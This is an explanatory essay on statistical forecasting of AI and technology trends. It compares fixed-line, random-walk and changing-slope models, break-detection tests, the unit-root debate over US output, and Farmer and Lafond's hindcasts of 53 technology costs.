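# When small, consistent deviations from AI trends add up to a new trend

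## Three ways a run of small misses can end

Trend extrapolation, one of the main ways people forecast progress in artificial intelligence, means fitting a line to a quantity's past values and extending it to predict future ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, names two groups that use this method: Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what those models can do. Both keep and extend trend series, which are records of a quantity over time, such as the computation used to train a model or its score on a set of tests.

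Most of these series grow exponentially. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth in training compute for frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI puts the growth in language models' training datasets at 3.7-fold a year. On an ordinary graph, such a series looks almost flat at first and then climbs too steeply to fit. Forecasters therefore plot it on a log scale, where equal steps mean equal multiplications and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. In base-10 logarithms a tenfold increase is one unit, so fivefold growth a year is a slope of 0.7 units a year. Only some measures of test performance need a log scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, already rises in a roughly straight line (14 points a year since September 2024, on Epoch AI's figures). METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model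 completes half the time, does need one, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes its logarithm before fitting any trend.

New points seldom land exactly on the trend line. The gap between a point and the line is its residual, and residuals that scatter on both sides give no reason to revise a forecast. A run is harder to judge because several models in succession each gain a little more than the line implies, yet none looks strange alone. If a record-setting training run came every two months, each would add about 0.12 log units at the old rate. If each added 0.05 more than that, or about 12 per cent more compute per release, compute would grow tenfold a year instead of fivefold.

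Sarma and colleagues credit extrapolation with resting on observable data, but note that it assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. After a run of small misses, the trend may already have broken without anyone being able to tell. What a forecaster should conclude depends on the random process behind the misses.

### The models

The simplest candidate is a fixed line plus independent noise:

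y(t) = a + b·t + e(t)

Here y is the quantity on the log scale, t counts steps, a is the starting level, b is the slope and e(t) is a random error, drawn independently at each step. Statisticians call this a trend-stationary model. Because the errors are independent, the best forecast is always the line itself, wherever the last point fell. A looser version lets neighbouring errors resemble each other, as long as the resemblance fades as the steps get further apart. A high point may then have high neighbours, but the series still returns to the line.

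The second candidate is a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + d + e(t)

Each value is the last value plus an average step d, the drift, plus noise. The equation looks like a small change from the first, and it isn't. *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals*, a set of course notes from Southern Methodist University, solves it forward from the starting value:

y(t) = y(0) + d·t + e(1) + e(2) + … + e(t)

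There is still a straight line in it, but the noise around that line is now the sum of every shock since the series began. A series whose shocks never fade has what economists call a unit root. The notes simulate a hundred points from each model, with the same slope and the same size of error. The points from the fixed line flick back and forth across it. The random walk turns slowly and crosses a line drawn through its middle only now and then, so long stretches on one side are its normal behaviour. (Its forecast errors also widen with the horizon, while those of the fixed line do not.)

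The two models also anchor a forecast in different places. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, points out that a regression line passes through the centre of the data and hardly moves when one more observation arrives. The random-walk forecast for k steps ahead, y(n) + k·d, starts from the latest value y(n), so each new observation shifts the whole forecast.

In the third model the slope itself can change. It may do so once, at a break date T:

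y(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − T) + e(t)

Up to T the slope is b, and afterwards it is b + c. Or the slope may shift a little at every step, which takes two equations:

level(t) = level(t−1) + slope(t−1) + u(t)

slope(t) = slope(t−1) + w(t)

The noise term u disturbs the level, and w disturbs the slope. Pollock's *Structural Time-Series Models* uses these two terms to show that the candidate models belong to one family. If w is zero, the slope stays constant and the model is a random walk with drift. If only u is zero, the result is a smooth curve whose direction wanders. If both are zero, the result is a straight line. Durbin's *Introduction to state space time series analysis* (2004) adds an error in the observation, which turns the last case into the fixed line plus noise. Choosing among the models therefore means judging how much of the noise is in the observation, how much is in the level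 and how much is in the slope.

### What becomes of a shock

A release 0.05 log units above expectation is 12 per cent higher than expected. If the trend is a fixed line with independent noise, this surprise has no expected effect on the next release. If the series is a random walk, the surprise makes every later value 12 per cent higher than it would have been. MathWorks' software documentation page *Trend stationary vs difference stationary* describes the same contrast: the effects of shocks eventually disappear from a series with a deterministic trend but are permanent in one with a stochastic trend. If the 0.05 is instead a change in the slope, the series stands 0.05 above the old line after one step, 0.30 after six and 0.60 after twelve.

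A level shift is a lasting jump or drop that leaves the growth rate unchanged. Durbin gives the clear example of the monthly number of car drivers killed or seriously injured in Great Britain, which dropped suddenly in early 1983, when the seat belt law came in. A regime change is a lasting change in the growth rate. A structural break is any date at which the level or slope of the fitted trend changes, so the term covers both. The difference between a level shift and a regime change matters a lot for planning. If training compute doubles every 5.2 months, a level shift to twice the trend puts the field 5.2 months ahead of its old schedule, and the lead stays that size. After a regime change to faster growth, the lead keeps growing.

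A random walk can wander far from its old trend line without a regime change. The drift and the typical size of the shocks stay the same, but the past shocks happen to add up to a large sum. Nau's example is the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1950 to 2009. On a log scale, the index appears to have distinct eras, with fast growth in the 1950s, stagnation in the 1970s and large swings from about 1995. But the monthly changes show no significant correlation with one another, and Nau judges the series an almost perfect random walk. The average monthly gain was 0.57 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.2 per cent. Over 120 months, that gives an expected gain of 0.68 natural-log units with a standard deviation of 0.46, so a decade with no growth is only one and a half standard deviations below the average. Anyone living through such a decade would have found it hard to believe that the drift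 had not changed.

Simulated random walks can also appear to have trends, even though no real events caused them. *Random walk model*, a companion web page to Nau's notes, describes running the same random walk repeatedly in a spreadsheet. The pictures differ dramatically, and many contain significant-looking trends or curves that seem to need a complicated model. If the noise is symmetric, the probability of six above-average steps in a row is one in 64 at any given starting point, but the chance of such a run somewhere in a hundred steps is about even.

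### Six releases at twice the trend

If six releases in a row each gain 0.05 log units more than the old trend predicts, the surpluses add up to 0.30. Since 10 to the power 0.30 is almost exactly 2, the sixth release has about twice the value that the old trend predicts. We can apply the models to this run to predict the value of the twelfth release.

| Model | How the forecast runs from release 6 | Gap from the old line at release 12 (log10 units) | Multiple of the old trend |
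|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line plus noise | Back to the old line | 0 | 1 |
| Random walk, old drift | From the latest point, at the old slope | 0.30 | 2 |
| Changed slope | From the latest point, at the new slope | 0.60 | 4 |

All three forecasts start from the same six numbers, so the fourfold spread between the lowest and the highest comes entirely from the choice of model. The spread widens with each release.

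The forecast of 1 is the hardest to defend here. Independent errors are unlikely to climb steadily from 0.05 to 0.30, and if the typical error is about 0.1, the last point alone is three standard deviations out. Many AI records are also frontier series, which keep only record-setting models and so can never fall. To return to its trend line, such a series has to stall or gain less than usual until the line catches up. In the compute example, where the old trend adds 0.7 over six releases, the series would have to gain only 0.4 over the second six to be back on the line at release 12. That can happen, perhaps because a laboratory brought forward a training run it would have done anyway, but the forecaster should be able to say why growth would slow.

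The forecast of 2 also assumes that the drift is known. In practice, forecasters estimate the drift from the record, and Nau notes that the obvious estimate, the average step, depends only on the first and last points. Suppose that 24 steps at exactly the old rate came before the six fast ones. The average over all thirty steps is then 0.01 higher than the old rate, and using it as the drift raises the forecast for release 12 from 2 times the old trend to about 2.3 times. So a random-walk forecaster responds to a run mostly by moving the starting point of the forecast and only slightly by changing the slope.

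The 4 holds only if the cause of the surplus persists. Six points are not enough to establish that it will, and how far they fall short depends on the noise.

### Four releases or sixteen

Suppose now that the slope really has changed, so that each step gains an extra 0.05, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. To keep the calculation simple, assume the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and knows when the change began. How many releases must pass before the estimated change is two standard errors above zero, the usual rough threshold for taking an effect seriously?

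With independent noise around the line, the k-th release after the change should sit 0.05k above the old line. Measured against the noise, that is 0.05k/0.1, or half of k. Independent pieces of evidence combine by adding their squares:

(0.05·1/0.1)² + (0.05·2/0.1)² + … + (0.05·n/0.1)² = 0.25 × (1² + 2² + … + n²)

The square root of this sum is the expected distance from zero in standard errors. It is 0.5 after one release, 1.1 after two, 1.9 after three and 2.7 after four, when it first passes the threshold. Later points count for much more than early ones because the gap keeps widening while the noise stays the same size.

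In a random walk the gap also widens, but noise accumulates too. The position of the series after n steps contains no information beyond what is in the individual steps. Each step has an expected surplus of 0.05 and noise of 0.1, so after n steps the expected surplus is 0.05n and the noise is 0.1√n. The ratio of surplus to noise is therefore 0.5√n, which reaches 2 after 16 steps.

At one release every two months, the four releases needed around a fixed line take eight months, and the sixteen needed in a random walk take two years and eight months. By the sixteenth, the series would stand at more than six times the old trend, yet a forecaster who believed in the random walk would, on average, only just have reached the threshold for noticing the change. Luck can mask the change as easily as exaggerate it, so the observed surplus has only an even chance of exceeding two standard errors at that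 point. Halving the extra slope to 0.025 lengthens the wait from four releases to six around a fixed line, and from sixteen to sixty-four in a random walk. Real forecasters must also estimate the old slope and guess the date of the change, and both lengthen the wait.

Using the same arithmetic, two people can read the run of six very differently. If one assumes independent errors of 0.1 around the line, the run is 4.8 standard errors from zero. If the other assumes that 0.1 is the size of the random part of each step, the run is 1.2 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable.

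### Watching for a change

Checking each new point on its own is a poor way to catch small, steady misses, since a surplus of half a standard deviation would never trip an alarm set at two or three. Bourazas explains in *Statistical Process Control* that this kind of check works well for large, abrupt shifts but ignores the information in recent history. The standard remedy, from factory quality control, is the cumulative sum (CUSUM), which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954.

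The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* builds the CUSUM test from the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if the change has happened divided by its probability if the change hasn't happened. The test keeps a running total of the logarithm of this ratio, which tends to fall before a change and rise after it. Whenever the total drops below zero, the test resets it to zero, so that later evidence doesn't first have to offset a large negative total from a long quiet period. The test signals a change when the total rises above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches changes sooner but produces more false alarms.

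For a random walk the right thing to feed in is the gain at each step. With a possible extra drift of 0.05 and noise of 0.1, each step adds

5 × (surplus − 0.025)

to the total. A step exactly on the old trend subtracts 0.125, and one with the full surplus of 0.05 adds 0.125. Our six releases bring the total to 0.75. Since the total is a logarithm, that converts to a likelihood ratio of e to the power 0.75, or about 2.1: the run is roughly twice as probable under the steeper slope as under the old one. Run the same comparison on the assumption of a fixed line with independent errors and the ratio is about 87,000. The chapter's method assumes independent observations and a known starting value, and here one can see how much rides on the first condition. Feed in a random walk's residuals from a fixed line, which are anything but independent, and the total will sooner or later cross any threshold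 with no change in the drift at all.

CUSUM works forward, as the data arrive. Looking back over a finished record, analysts more often fit two segments. They try each plausible break date, fit two joined lines with different slopes, and keep the date that leaves the smallest squared residuals. The trouble is that two segments always fit at least as well as one, because a single line is just the case in which both slopes are equal. The extra flexibility needs a price, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) sets one. For normally distributed errors it is, up to a constant,

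BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

where n is the number of points, S the sum of squared residuals and k the number of fitted parameters. The lower score wins. A second segment costs two parameters, the new slope and the break date. With twenty points that adds 6.0 to the score, so the bend has to cut the squared residuals by about 26 per cent to pay for itself.

*I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this method to the logarithms of METR's time horizons and finds that the two-segment fit is better. A commenter with long experience of such regressions warned that the location of the bend is not robust and asked for a test that drops points at random, refits, and checks where the bend falls. The middle half of the estimates fell between February and May 2024, but the 5th percentile was the start of 2023. A fit of this kind can give good grounds for believing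 in a bend while leaving its date uncertain by a year or more, so it is risky to name a cause from the date alone.

Another commenter found the BIC arbitrary and preferred to start with explicit odds, such as four to one in favour of a single line, and update them on the data. This is more demanding, but since no formula removes the need for a prior, I think it is also more honest about what a short run can show.

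In the example's random walk, the six fast releases reduce the odds in favor of the old slope from four to one to a little under two to one. After sixteen such releases, the odds would be a little under two to one in favor of the new slope.

Neither the BIC nor the prior odds help if the comparison leaves out the right model. Comparisons between one line and two usually assume independent errors in both models. A random walk stays on one side of any line for long stretches, so the comparison will often favor two lines over one even though the drift never changed. The comparison therefore has to include a random walk too. Unit-root tests are used to distinguish a random walk from a line with a break, and the longest argument over how to do this concerns US national output.

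## US national output: a random walk or a broken trend?

Economists long pictured output as following a rising line, with recessions pushing it below the line and recoveries bringing it back. Nelson and Plosser (1982), in *Trends and random walks in macroeconomic time series*, tested this view on 14 annual records of the US economy, including gross national product (GNP, the total output of a country's residents), industrial production, employment and consumer prices. They could not reject a unit root for any of the records except the unemployment rate. On their reading, a recession lowers the forecast for every later year, not just the next one or two.

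### The Dickey-Fuller test

The standard test for a unit root takes its name from the statisticians David Dickey and Wayne Fuller, who published it in 1979. To see how it works, start with a series that does return to a line, and suppose that a fraction φ of any gap between the two survives from one year to the next. The yearly change is then

y(t) − y(t−1) = b + ρ·gap(t−1) + u(t), where ρ = φ − 1

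Here b is normal growth and u(t) is new noise. If φ is 0.9, ρ is −0.1, and a series 10 per cent above its trend line grows about one percentage point less than normal the next year. In a random walk the whole gap persists, so φ is 1 and ρ is 0.

Nobody knows the line in advance, so the test leaves it to a regression. Byrne and Perman (2006), in *Unit Roots and Structural Breaks*, give the usual form, which in words is

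yearly change = constant + time trend + ρ·(last year's level) + recent changes + noise

The recent changes account for short-run momentum. The analyst divides the estimate of ρ by its standard error and checks whether the result is negative enough to rule out a ρ of zero. At the 5 per cent level, the threshold is about −3.45 for a hundred observations, compared with −1.65 in an ordinary regression. It has to be stricter because a line fitted to a random walk tilts towards wherever the series went, which makes the series seem to keep returning to the line.

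The test assumes a unit root unless the data provide strong evidence against it. Thirteen failures to reject the unit root are therefore strong evidence for it only if the test has good power, meaning a high probability of rejecting a unit root that isn't there, and the test doesn't have good power. Lee and Strazicich (2003), in *Minimum Lagrange multiplier unit root test with two structural breaks*, simulated series of 100 points that return to a fixed line, with nine-tenths of each gap from the line remaining at the next step. The tests they compared, which allow for two breaks, rejected the unit root in only 10 to 25 per cent of cases. Rejecting at random one time in twenty would give 5 per cent.

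Over a short period, a slow return to trend is hard to tell from no return. Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, fitted both kinds of model to quarterly US GNP from 1948 to 1987, and each had a typical quarterly error of 1.0 per cent. If output was 1 per cent higher than expected, the trend-stationary model's forecasts for the next four quarters rose by 1.3, 1.4, 1.4 and 1.3 per cent, and the unit-root model's rose by 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 and 1.6 per cent. After that, the effect fades slowly to zero in the trend-stationary model but stays at 1.6 per cent permanently in the unit-root model. To tell the models apart, an analyst needs to see whether output returns to trend after several large deviations, and forty years of data contain few of those. More frequent readings add data points but not many such episodes, so monthly data would help little with AI series that span only a few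 years.

### One break at a known date

Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, found a different fault in the standard test. If a series stays close to a rising line, drops once, and then stays close to a lower line with the same slope, a single straight line fitted to the whole record misses in the same direction for years. Each gap resembles the one before it, so the estimate of ρ is close to zero and the test indicates a unit root. Perron showed that a longer record does not fix this.

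To fix this, Perron added terms for one break to the Dickey-Fuller regression. He used a step if the level changed, a new slope if the growth rate changed, or both. He chose the break dates from known historical events. For the Nelson-Plosser series, he used the crash of 1929, which he modeled as a drop in level. For quarterly post-war GNP, he used the oil price shock of 1973, which he modeled as a change to slower growth.

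This reversed most of the earlier conclusions. Perron rejected the unit root for 10 of the 13 series in which Nelson and Plosser had failed to reject it (his own count of 11 out of 14 includes unemployment). The exceptions were consumer prices, interest rates and the velocity of money, which measures how fast money changes hands. He also rejected it for post-war GNP. On this view, US output returns to its trend after ordinary shocks, and only the events of 1929 and 1973 moved the trend itself.

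Perron says openly that the conclusion depends on treating the events of 1929 and 1973 as coming from outside the process that produces ordinary fluctuations. That may be reasonable for describing the past, but it helps a forecaster much less, because the model gives no probability that another such event will happen next year.

The two sides were also closer than their labels suggest, since they still disagree only about how often permanent shocks arrive. A random walk is a line whose level shifts at every step, while the line in Perron's model shifted once. Byrne and Perman note that the distinction blurs as analysts allow more breaks. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, suggest reading the single break loosely, as a metaphor for a few large events that set the path of output for a decade or two.

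### Searching for the date

Perron's critical values assume that the analyst picked the break date without looking at the data. Banerjee and colleagues doubted that anyone could have picked 1973 that way, since we choose that date because we know slower growth followed it.

Christiano worked out how much this matters using the F statistic, which here measures how much better a trend line fits when its level and slope can change at a given date. The textbook threshold for significance at the 5 per cent level was 3.1. He generated 1,000 artificial histories of GNP from a model with no break in it and calculated the statistic at 154 possible dates in each. The correct threshold was 5.5 for a date in the middle of the record, chosen in advance. It rose to 10.2 for an analyst who tries every date and keeps the best one, because at least one of the 154 dates nearly always looks like a turning point.

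The largest value in the real data was 6.14, for a break at the start of 1950. A little over 40 per cent of the artificial histories contained a larger value somewhere, though none of them had a break, so 6.14 is weak evidence of one, even though the textbook would treat it as overwhelming. Christiano admits that the threshold of 10.2 may be too harsh, since few researchers search so mechanically and so strict a threshold will miss real breaks. His milder versions did not support the break either. The evidence is similarly weaker than it looks for any break whose date comes from a search, including the April 2024 break in AI scores.

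Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, made the search for a break date part of the unit-root test. Their method runs Perron's regression once for each possible break date, keeps the date that gives the most negative statistic for ρ, and compares that statistic with a threshold strict enough to allow for the search. With thresholds simulated for records of this length, the test rejected the unit root in only three of the ten series for which Perron had rejected it: real GNP, nominal GNP and industrial production. Byrne and Perman report that with thresholds meant for very long records, the test rejected the unit root in six of the 13 series.

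Lumsdaine and Papell (1997), in *Multiple Trend Breaks And The Unit-Root Hypothesis*, then allowed two breaks with searched dates, and rejections of the unit root rose to five. Lee and Strazicich found a flaw in both tests that search for break dates. The null hypothesis in each is a random walk *without* a break, so a rejection may mean only that the series is a random walk with one. They simulated random walks with two level shifts, each five times the size of a typical shock, and gave a Lumsdaine-Papell type of test the correct dates. It rejected the unit root in 49 per cent of cases, when it should have done so in 5 per cent. With shifts twice as large, it did so in 96 per cent. Lee and Strazicich's own test allows breaks under both the null and the alternative hypothesis. Glynn, Perera and Verma (2007), in *Unit Root Tests and Structural Breaks*, list four series for which it rejects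 the unit root, including unemployment.

| Test | Breaks allowed | Source of the dates | Unit roots rejected, of the 13 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser | None | – | 0 |
| Perron | One | History | 10 |
| Zivot and Andrews | One | Search | 3 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell | Two | Search | 5 |
| Lee and Strazicich | Two | Search | 3 |

All five rows describe the same data, and Glynn and colleagues conclude that no consensus has emerged on the right method or the results. Ohanian and Kilian (1998), in *Is There a Trend Break in U.S. GNP?*, also object on the basis of economic theory that wars and depressions should have large but temporary effects. If so, the break models are wrong about what happened after 1929.

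An analyst who is sure that a break occurred may still know little about when it happened. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, report that when the break is small, the usual confidence intervals for its date contain the true date less often than they should. The method with the most accurate coverage can produce an interval as long as the whole record, sometimes even when the break is very large.

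### The price of the wrong model

Since the tests may never show which model is right, it helps to know how much each wrong choice would harm forecasts. Clements and Hendry (2000) worked this out with algebra and simulations in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*.

Suppose the data follow a fixed line with independent noise, but the forecaster uses a random walk. The forecast then carries the latest point's error forward. If the growth rate is known, the expected squared error is exactly twice that of the right model at every horizon. Now suppose the data follow a random walk, but the forecaster fits a fixed line. The longer the record, the further the latest point is likely to lie from the line. With 200 observations, the expected squared error one step ahead is about 28 times that of the right model. Far into the future, it is only about a fifth larger than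 that of the right model, because most of the error in both models then comes from the estimated growth rate, and the variance of that estimate is only a fifth larger for the fitted line than for the random walk.

Few AI series have 200 observations. For a record of 20, the formulas of Clements and Hendry, which allow for the forecaster having to estimate the trend, give roughly these multiples of the right model's squared error:

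| Truth | Model used | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line | Random walk | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Random walk | Fixed line | 3.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

For the next release or two, the random walk is the safer choice. At longer horizons the table seems to favour the line, but it doesn't show that fitting a line can give false confidence. In one simulation, Clements and Hendry generated random walks of 100 points with average growth of 2.5 per cent per step and shocks of 5 per cent. Fitting a line gave a standard error of 0.04 percentage points for the growth rate, but the estimates actually varied between simulations with a standard deviation of 0.51, twelve times as much. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to data from a fixed line, overstated the uncertainty about tenfold, so a forecaster who would rather overstate uncertainty than understate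 it should prefer the random walk.

The random walk even gave better forecasts than the true model when the record had fewer than 50 points and nine-tenths of each gap from the line carried over to the next step. The random walk has one parameter to estimate, compared with three for the true model. Clements and Hendry also tried both approaches on UK national income from 1870 to 1993. The simple fixed line was the least accurate of their four models up to about 50 years ahead. It did better only at longer horizons, where they had few forecasts to compare.

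Random-walk forecasts can also have low bias, though this is easy to misread. *Random Walk Forecasts of Stationary Processes Have Low Bias* (West and Lunsford, 2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) working paper, examines series that have no trend and return to a stable average, such as the growth rate of output. A random-walk forecast of such a series predicts that each value will equal the last. The average error, or bias, of these forecasts was generally one-tenth to one-half that of forecasts from a suitable model of the series.

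If every forecast equals the previous value, the errors are x(2) − x(1), x(3) − x(2) and so on. Their sum is just the last value minus the first, because everything else cancels, and dividing by the number of forecasts makes the average error small. Individual forecasts can still be poor. In the simulations of Lunsford and West (2023), an earlier version under the same title, the random walk forecast had the larger typical error in all 1,000 samples. So a forecaster whose errors average out to zero has not shown that the series is a random walk, because the method produces the same result on series that plainly aren't.

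### The slowdown of 1973

US growth after 1973 is the classic case of small shortfalls that turned out to be a new growth rate. Suppose the annual growth rate fell by one percentage point, which is roughly what happened. Output then falls behind the old trend by about 0.25 per cent each quarter, while a typical quarterly surprise in Christiano's models is 1.0 per cent. In his unit-root model, a surprise of that size builds for a few quarters and ends up moving the level of output by about 1.6 per cent. After n quarters, the expected shortfall is therefore 0.25n per cent and the accumulated noise is about 1.6√n per cent.

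By the end of 1987, 58 quarters after the spring of 1973, the shortfall should have been only 1.2 times the noise. Even someone who knew the old growth rate and the date of the change exactly would have to wait about 160 quarters, or forty years, for that ratio to reach the usual threshold of two. The same calculation with his trend-stationary model gives about nine years.

The formal evidence was slow to arrive. Christiano's data ran to the end of 1987, and a break in 1973 was not significant against his simulated thresholds even at the 10 per cent level, before any allowance for searching for the date. Perron, whose data ended a year earlier, could reject the unit root in GNP only by choosing the break date himself. In 1992, Banerjee and colleagues estimated the date from the data and could not reject a unit root for the United States. For three of the seven countries they studied, the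 best description was a random walk whose drift fell in the early 1970s, which combined the two sides of the dispute.

Economists believed growth had slowed before the tests established it. Christiano wrote in 1988 of a widespread sense that there had been a "productivity slowdown" in the 1970s. How long recognition took therefore depends on the standard of proof, and by the strict standard of the tests it took more than fourteen years.

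Waiting that long would have led to a large forecast error. If annual growth was roughly one percentage point lower after 1973, a forecaster who kept extending the pre-1973 line would have put output at the end of 1987 about 16 per cent too high. A forecaster who started from the latest figure each year but kept the old growth rate would have been too high by about one percentage point a year on average, compared with an ordinary yearly surprise of nearly three points.

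## The costs of 53 technologies as random walks

Decades of tests did not settle which model fits US output, in large part because it is a single series with few large shocks. Technology costs come in dozens of series, so a forecaster can skip the tests, make thousands of forecasts from old data and measure how far each one missed. Farmer and Lafond (2015) did this in *How predictable is technological progress?*, using a generalised Moore's law. Gordon Moore originally predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In the general version, each technology's cost falls exponentially at its own rate.

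### Forecasting years that have already happened

Most of the data come from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers included the cost and price records they could find. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, from transistors and DNA sequencing to polystyrene and Japanese beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. They measure costs in natural logarithms, where a small change is close to a percentage change. Transistor costs fell by 0.50 a year, solar modules by 0.10 and American milk by 0.02. Many of the records cover only 15 or 20 years.

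The test is called hindcasting. The forecaster picks a past year, forecasts each later year using only the data up to that point, and compares the forecasts with what happened. Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift from the last five yearly changes and extended the line from the latest cost up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year gave 6,391 forecasts. They used only five changes, a tiny sample, because a short window leaves more years to forecast.

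Farmer and Lafond preferred the random walk to a regression on time because it forecast better on average, especially a few years ahead. Their series were far too short for unit-root tests to be useful. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had already run a similar exercise on almost the same data with fixed trend lines. Farmer and Lafond say that the short-term forecasts in that exercise were less accurate, and that combining errors from different horizons required ad hoc assumptions. A random walk needs no such assumptions because it gives a formula for how the errors should grow with the horizon.

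The design does let in some hindsight. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's full record to decide whether it was improving, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have done. Nuclear electricity, whose cost rose over its record, dropped out at this stage. The sample also leans heavily on one food. US milk has 79 years of data, and by my count it supplies about 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or a fifth. (Giving each technology equal weight did not change the results in any important way.)

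### Where the error comes from

Suppose the forecaster estimates the drift from the last m steps and forecasts τ steps ahead. The true drift is d, the estimate is d̂, and each step has independent noise with standard deviation K. The forecast is the latest value plus τ·d̂, so the error is

error = τ·(d − d̂) + e(n+1) + e(n+2) + … + e(n+τ)

The e terms are the shocks still to come. There are τ of them, each with variance K², so together they have variance τK². The other part comes from the drift. An average of m steps has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any mistake in it by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ². Past shocks cause the first part and future shocks the second, so the two are independent and their variances add:

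variance of the error = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

For a record of 15 steps this gives the following, with a fixed line alongside whose noise has the same standard deviation K.

| Steps ahead | Future shocks (τ) | Drift error (τ²/m) | Standard error, random walk | Standard error, fixed line with known parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.07 | 1.03 K | K |
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 2.58 K | K |
| 15 | 15 | 15 | 5.48 K | K |

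The random walk's band is almost the same as the fixed line's one step ahead, but more than five times as wide fifteen steps ahead. If K is 0.1 on a base-10 scale, one standard error at that distance is a factor of 3.5 for the random walk and 26 per cent for the fixed line. Estimating the line from the same record closes little of this gap, since it raises the fixed line's standard error to only 1.13 K at one step, 1.23 K at five and 1.60 K at fifteen.

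The two sources of error are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the data record. At longer horizons, uncertainty about the drift is the larger source, as in a ten-year forecast based on three years of data.

The forecaster also has to estimate K. With m past steps, dividing the errors by the estimated K rather than the true one multiplies their expected square by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor is 1.17 for 15 steps but 2 for the five that Farmer and Lafond used. The divided errors follow a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal.

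The formula makes a small difference in the earlier example, where six releases each beat the old trend by 0.05 and K is 0.1. With the drift known, the total surplus of 0.30 was 1.2 standard errors. If the forecaster has to estimate the old drift from 24 earlier steps, the standard error rises to 0.1 × √7.5, or 0.27, and the same surplus is only 1.1 standard errors.

### Steps that resemble their neighbours

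The real hindcast errors were too large for this formula. Their mean square was about twice what independent steps would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let each step carry over part of the previous shock:

y(t) − y(t−1) = d + v(t) + θ·v(t−1)

Statisticians call this an integrated moving average model, or IMA(1,1). The v terms are independent shocks, and θ is the fraction that spills into the next step. With θ above zero, a shock of size v ends up moving the level by (1 + θ)·v, and neighbouring steps have a correlation of θ/(1 + θ²). If K is still the standard deviation of a whole step, the error variance becomes

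K²·[(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²)·(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

which returns to the simpler formula when θ is zero.

Farmer and Lafond had too few points to estimate θ separately for each technology, so they used the single value that best matched the size of the errors across all of them, 0.63. With that θ and 15 past steps, the standard error one step ahead stays at 1.03 K. It rises from 2.58 K to 3.37 K five steps ahead and from 5.48 K to 7.37 K fifteen steps ahead, so the band is about a third wider at both longer horizons.

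Autocorrelation also makes runs more common. A θ of 0.63 implies a correlation of 0.45 between neighbouring steps. If the noise is normal, an above-average step then has a 65 per cent chance of being followed by another. For the six fast releases, with the drift again estimated from 24 steps, the standard error grows to 0.36, so the surplus is only 0.8 standard errors.

The 0.63 is uncertain. Averaging the separate estimates for each technology, after dropping eight that had clearly failed, gave a θ of only 0.25. Farmer and Lafond note that θ is hard to estimate from such short series, and they leave open whether the model is correctly specified. Part of the correlation may also come from averaging, since many of the yearly figures are averages over the year. Averaging a random walk this way produces a θ of about 0.27 even if the underlying steps are independent. AI models are released on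 particular dates, so this part of the correlation may not apply to them. Occasional changes in drift could explain some of the rest, because they make the errors larger for a forecaster who fits a constant drift.

Farmer and Lafond use the formula to put all the errors on one scale. They divide each error by the technology's estimated K and by the factor for its horizon. The rescaled errors from a five-year forecast for transistors and a fifteen-year forecast for polystyrene should then follow the same Student t distribution. Transistors have a K of 0.24 and milk a K of 0.02, so at the same horizon a transistor cost 62 per cent above forecast is as surprising as a milk price 4 per cent above forecast.

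To test whether the errors collapsed onto this curve, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 copies of the data set and measured how far each was from the curve. With θ at 0.63, between 16 and 21 per cent of the copies were further from it than the real data, depending on the measure of distance, so the real data are consistent with the model. With θ at 0.25, the share was about 1 per cent or less, and independent steps fitted even worse. Farmer and Lafond had chosen 0.63 to fit the size of the errors, so the match in overall size is weak evidence for the model. The fit across 20 horizons is stronger evidence, because there might have been no single value of θ that fitted them all.

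Technologies that improved faster also had noisier costs. A straight line fitted to the 53 technologies gives K as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, and explains 87 per cent of the variation in K. So a forecast error that would be alarming for the price of milk is ordinary for a technology that improves by half every year or two.

### Solar modules

Farmer and Lafond used the method to forecast the price of solar modules from 2013, when a watt of capacity cost $0.82, down from about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars). They estimated a drift of −0.10 a year and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. The noise is that large partly because prices moved far from their trend line in the early 2000s.

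These figures imply a median price of about 15 cents in 2030. The standard error is 1.03 log units, so the range within two standard errors is 2 cents to about $1.20. Farmer and Lafond estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Their estimate would have been about 1 per cent if they had treated the steps as independent.

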